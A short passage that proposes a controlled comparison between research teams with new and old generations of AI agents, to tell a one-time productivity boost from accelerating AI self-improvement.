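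It would be more convincing if a company ran a controlled comparison, giving a new generation of agents to some research teams while similar teams kept the old one for six months. If the new agents gave a one-time boost, the teams using them would pull ahead early and then keep roughly the same lead, but if they increased the rate of progress, the lead would keep growing. For the self-improvement loop to accelerate, the lead would also have to be larger when the company repeated the comparison with the next generation.
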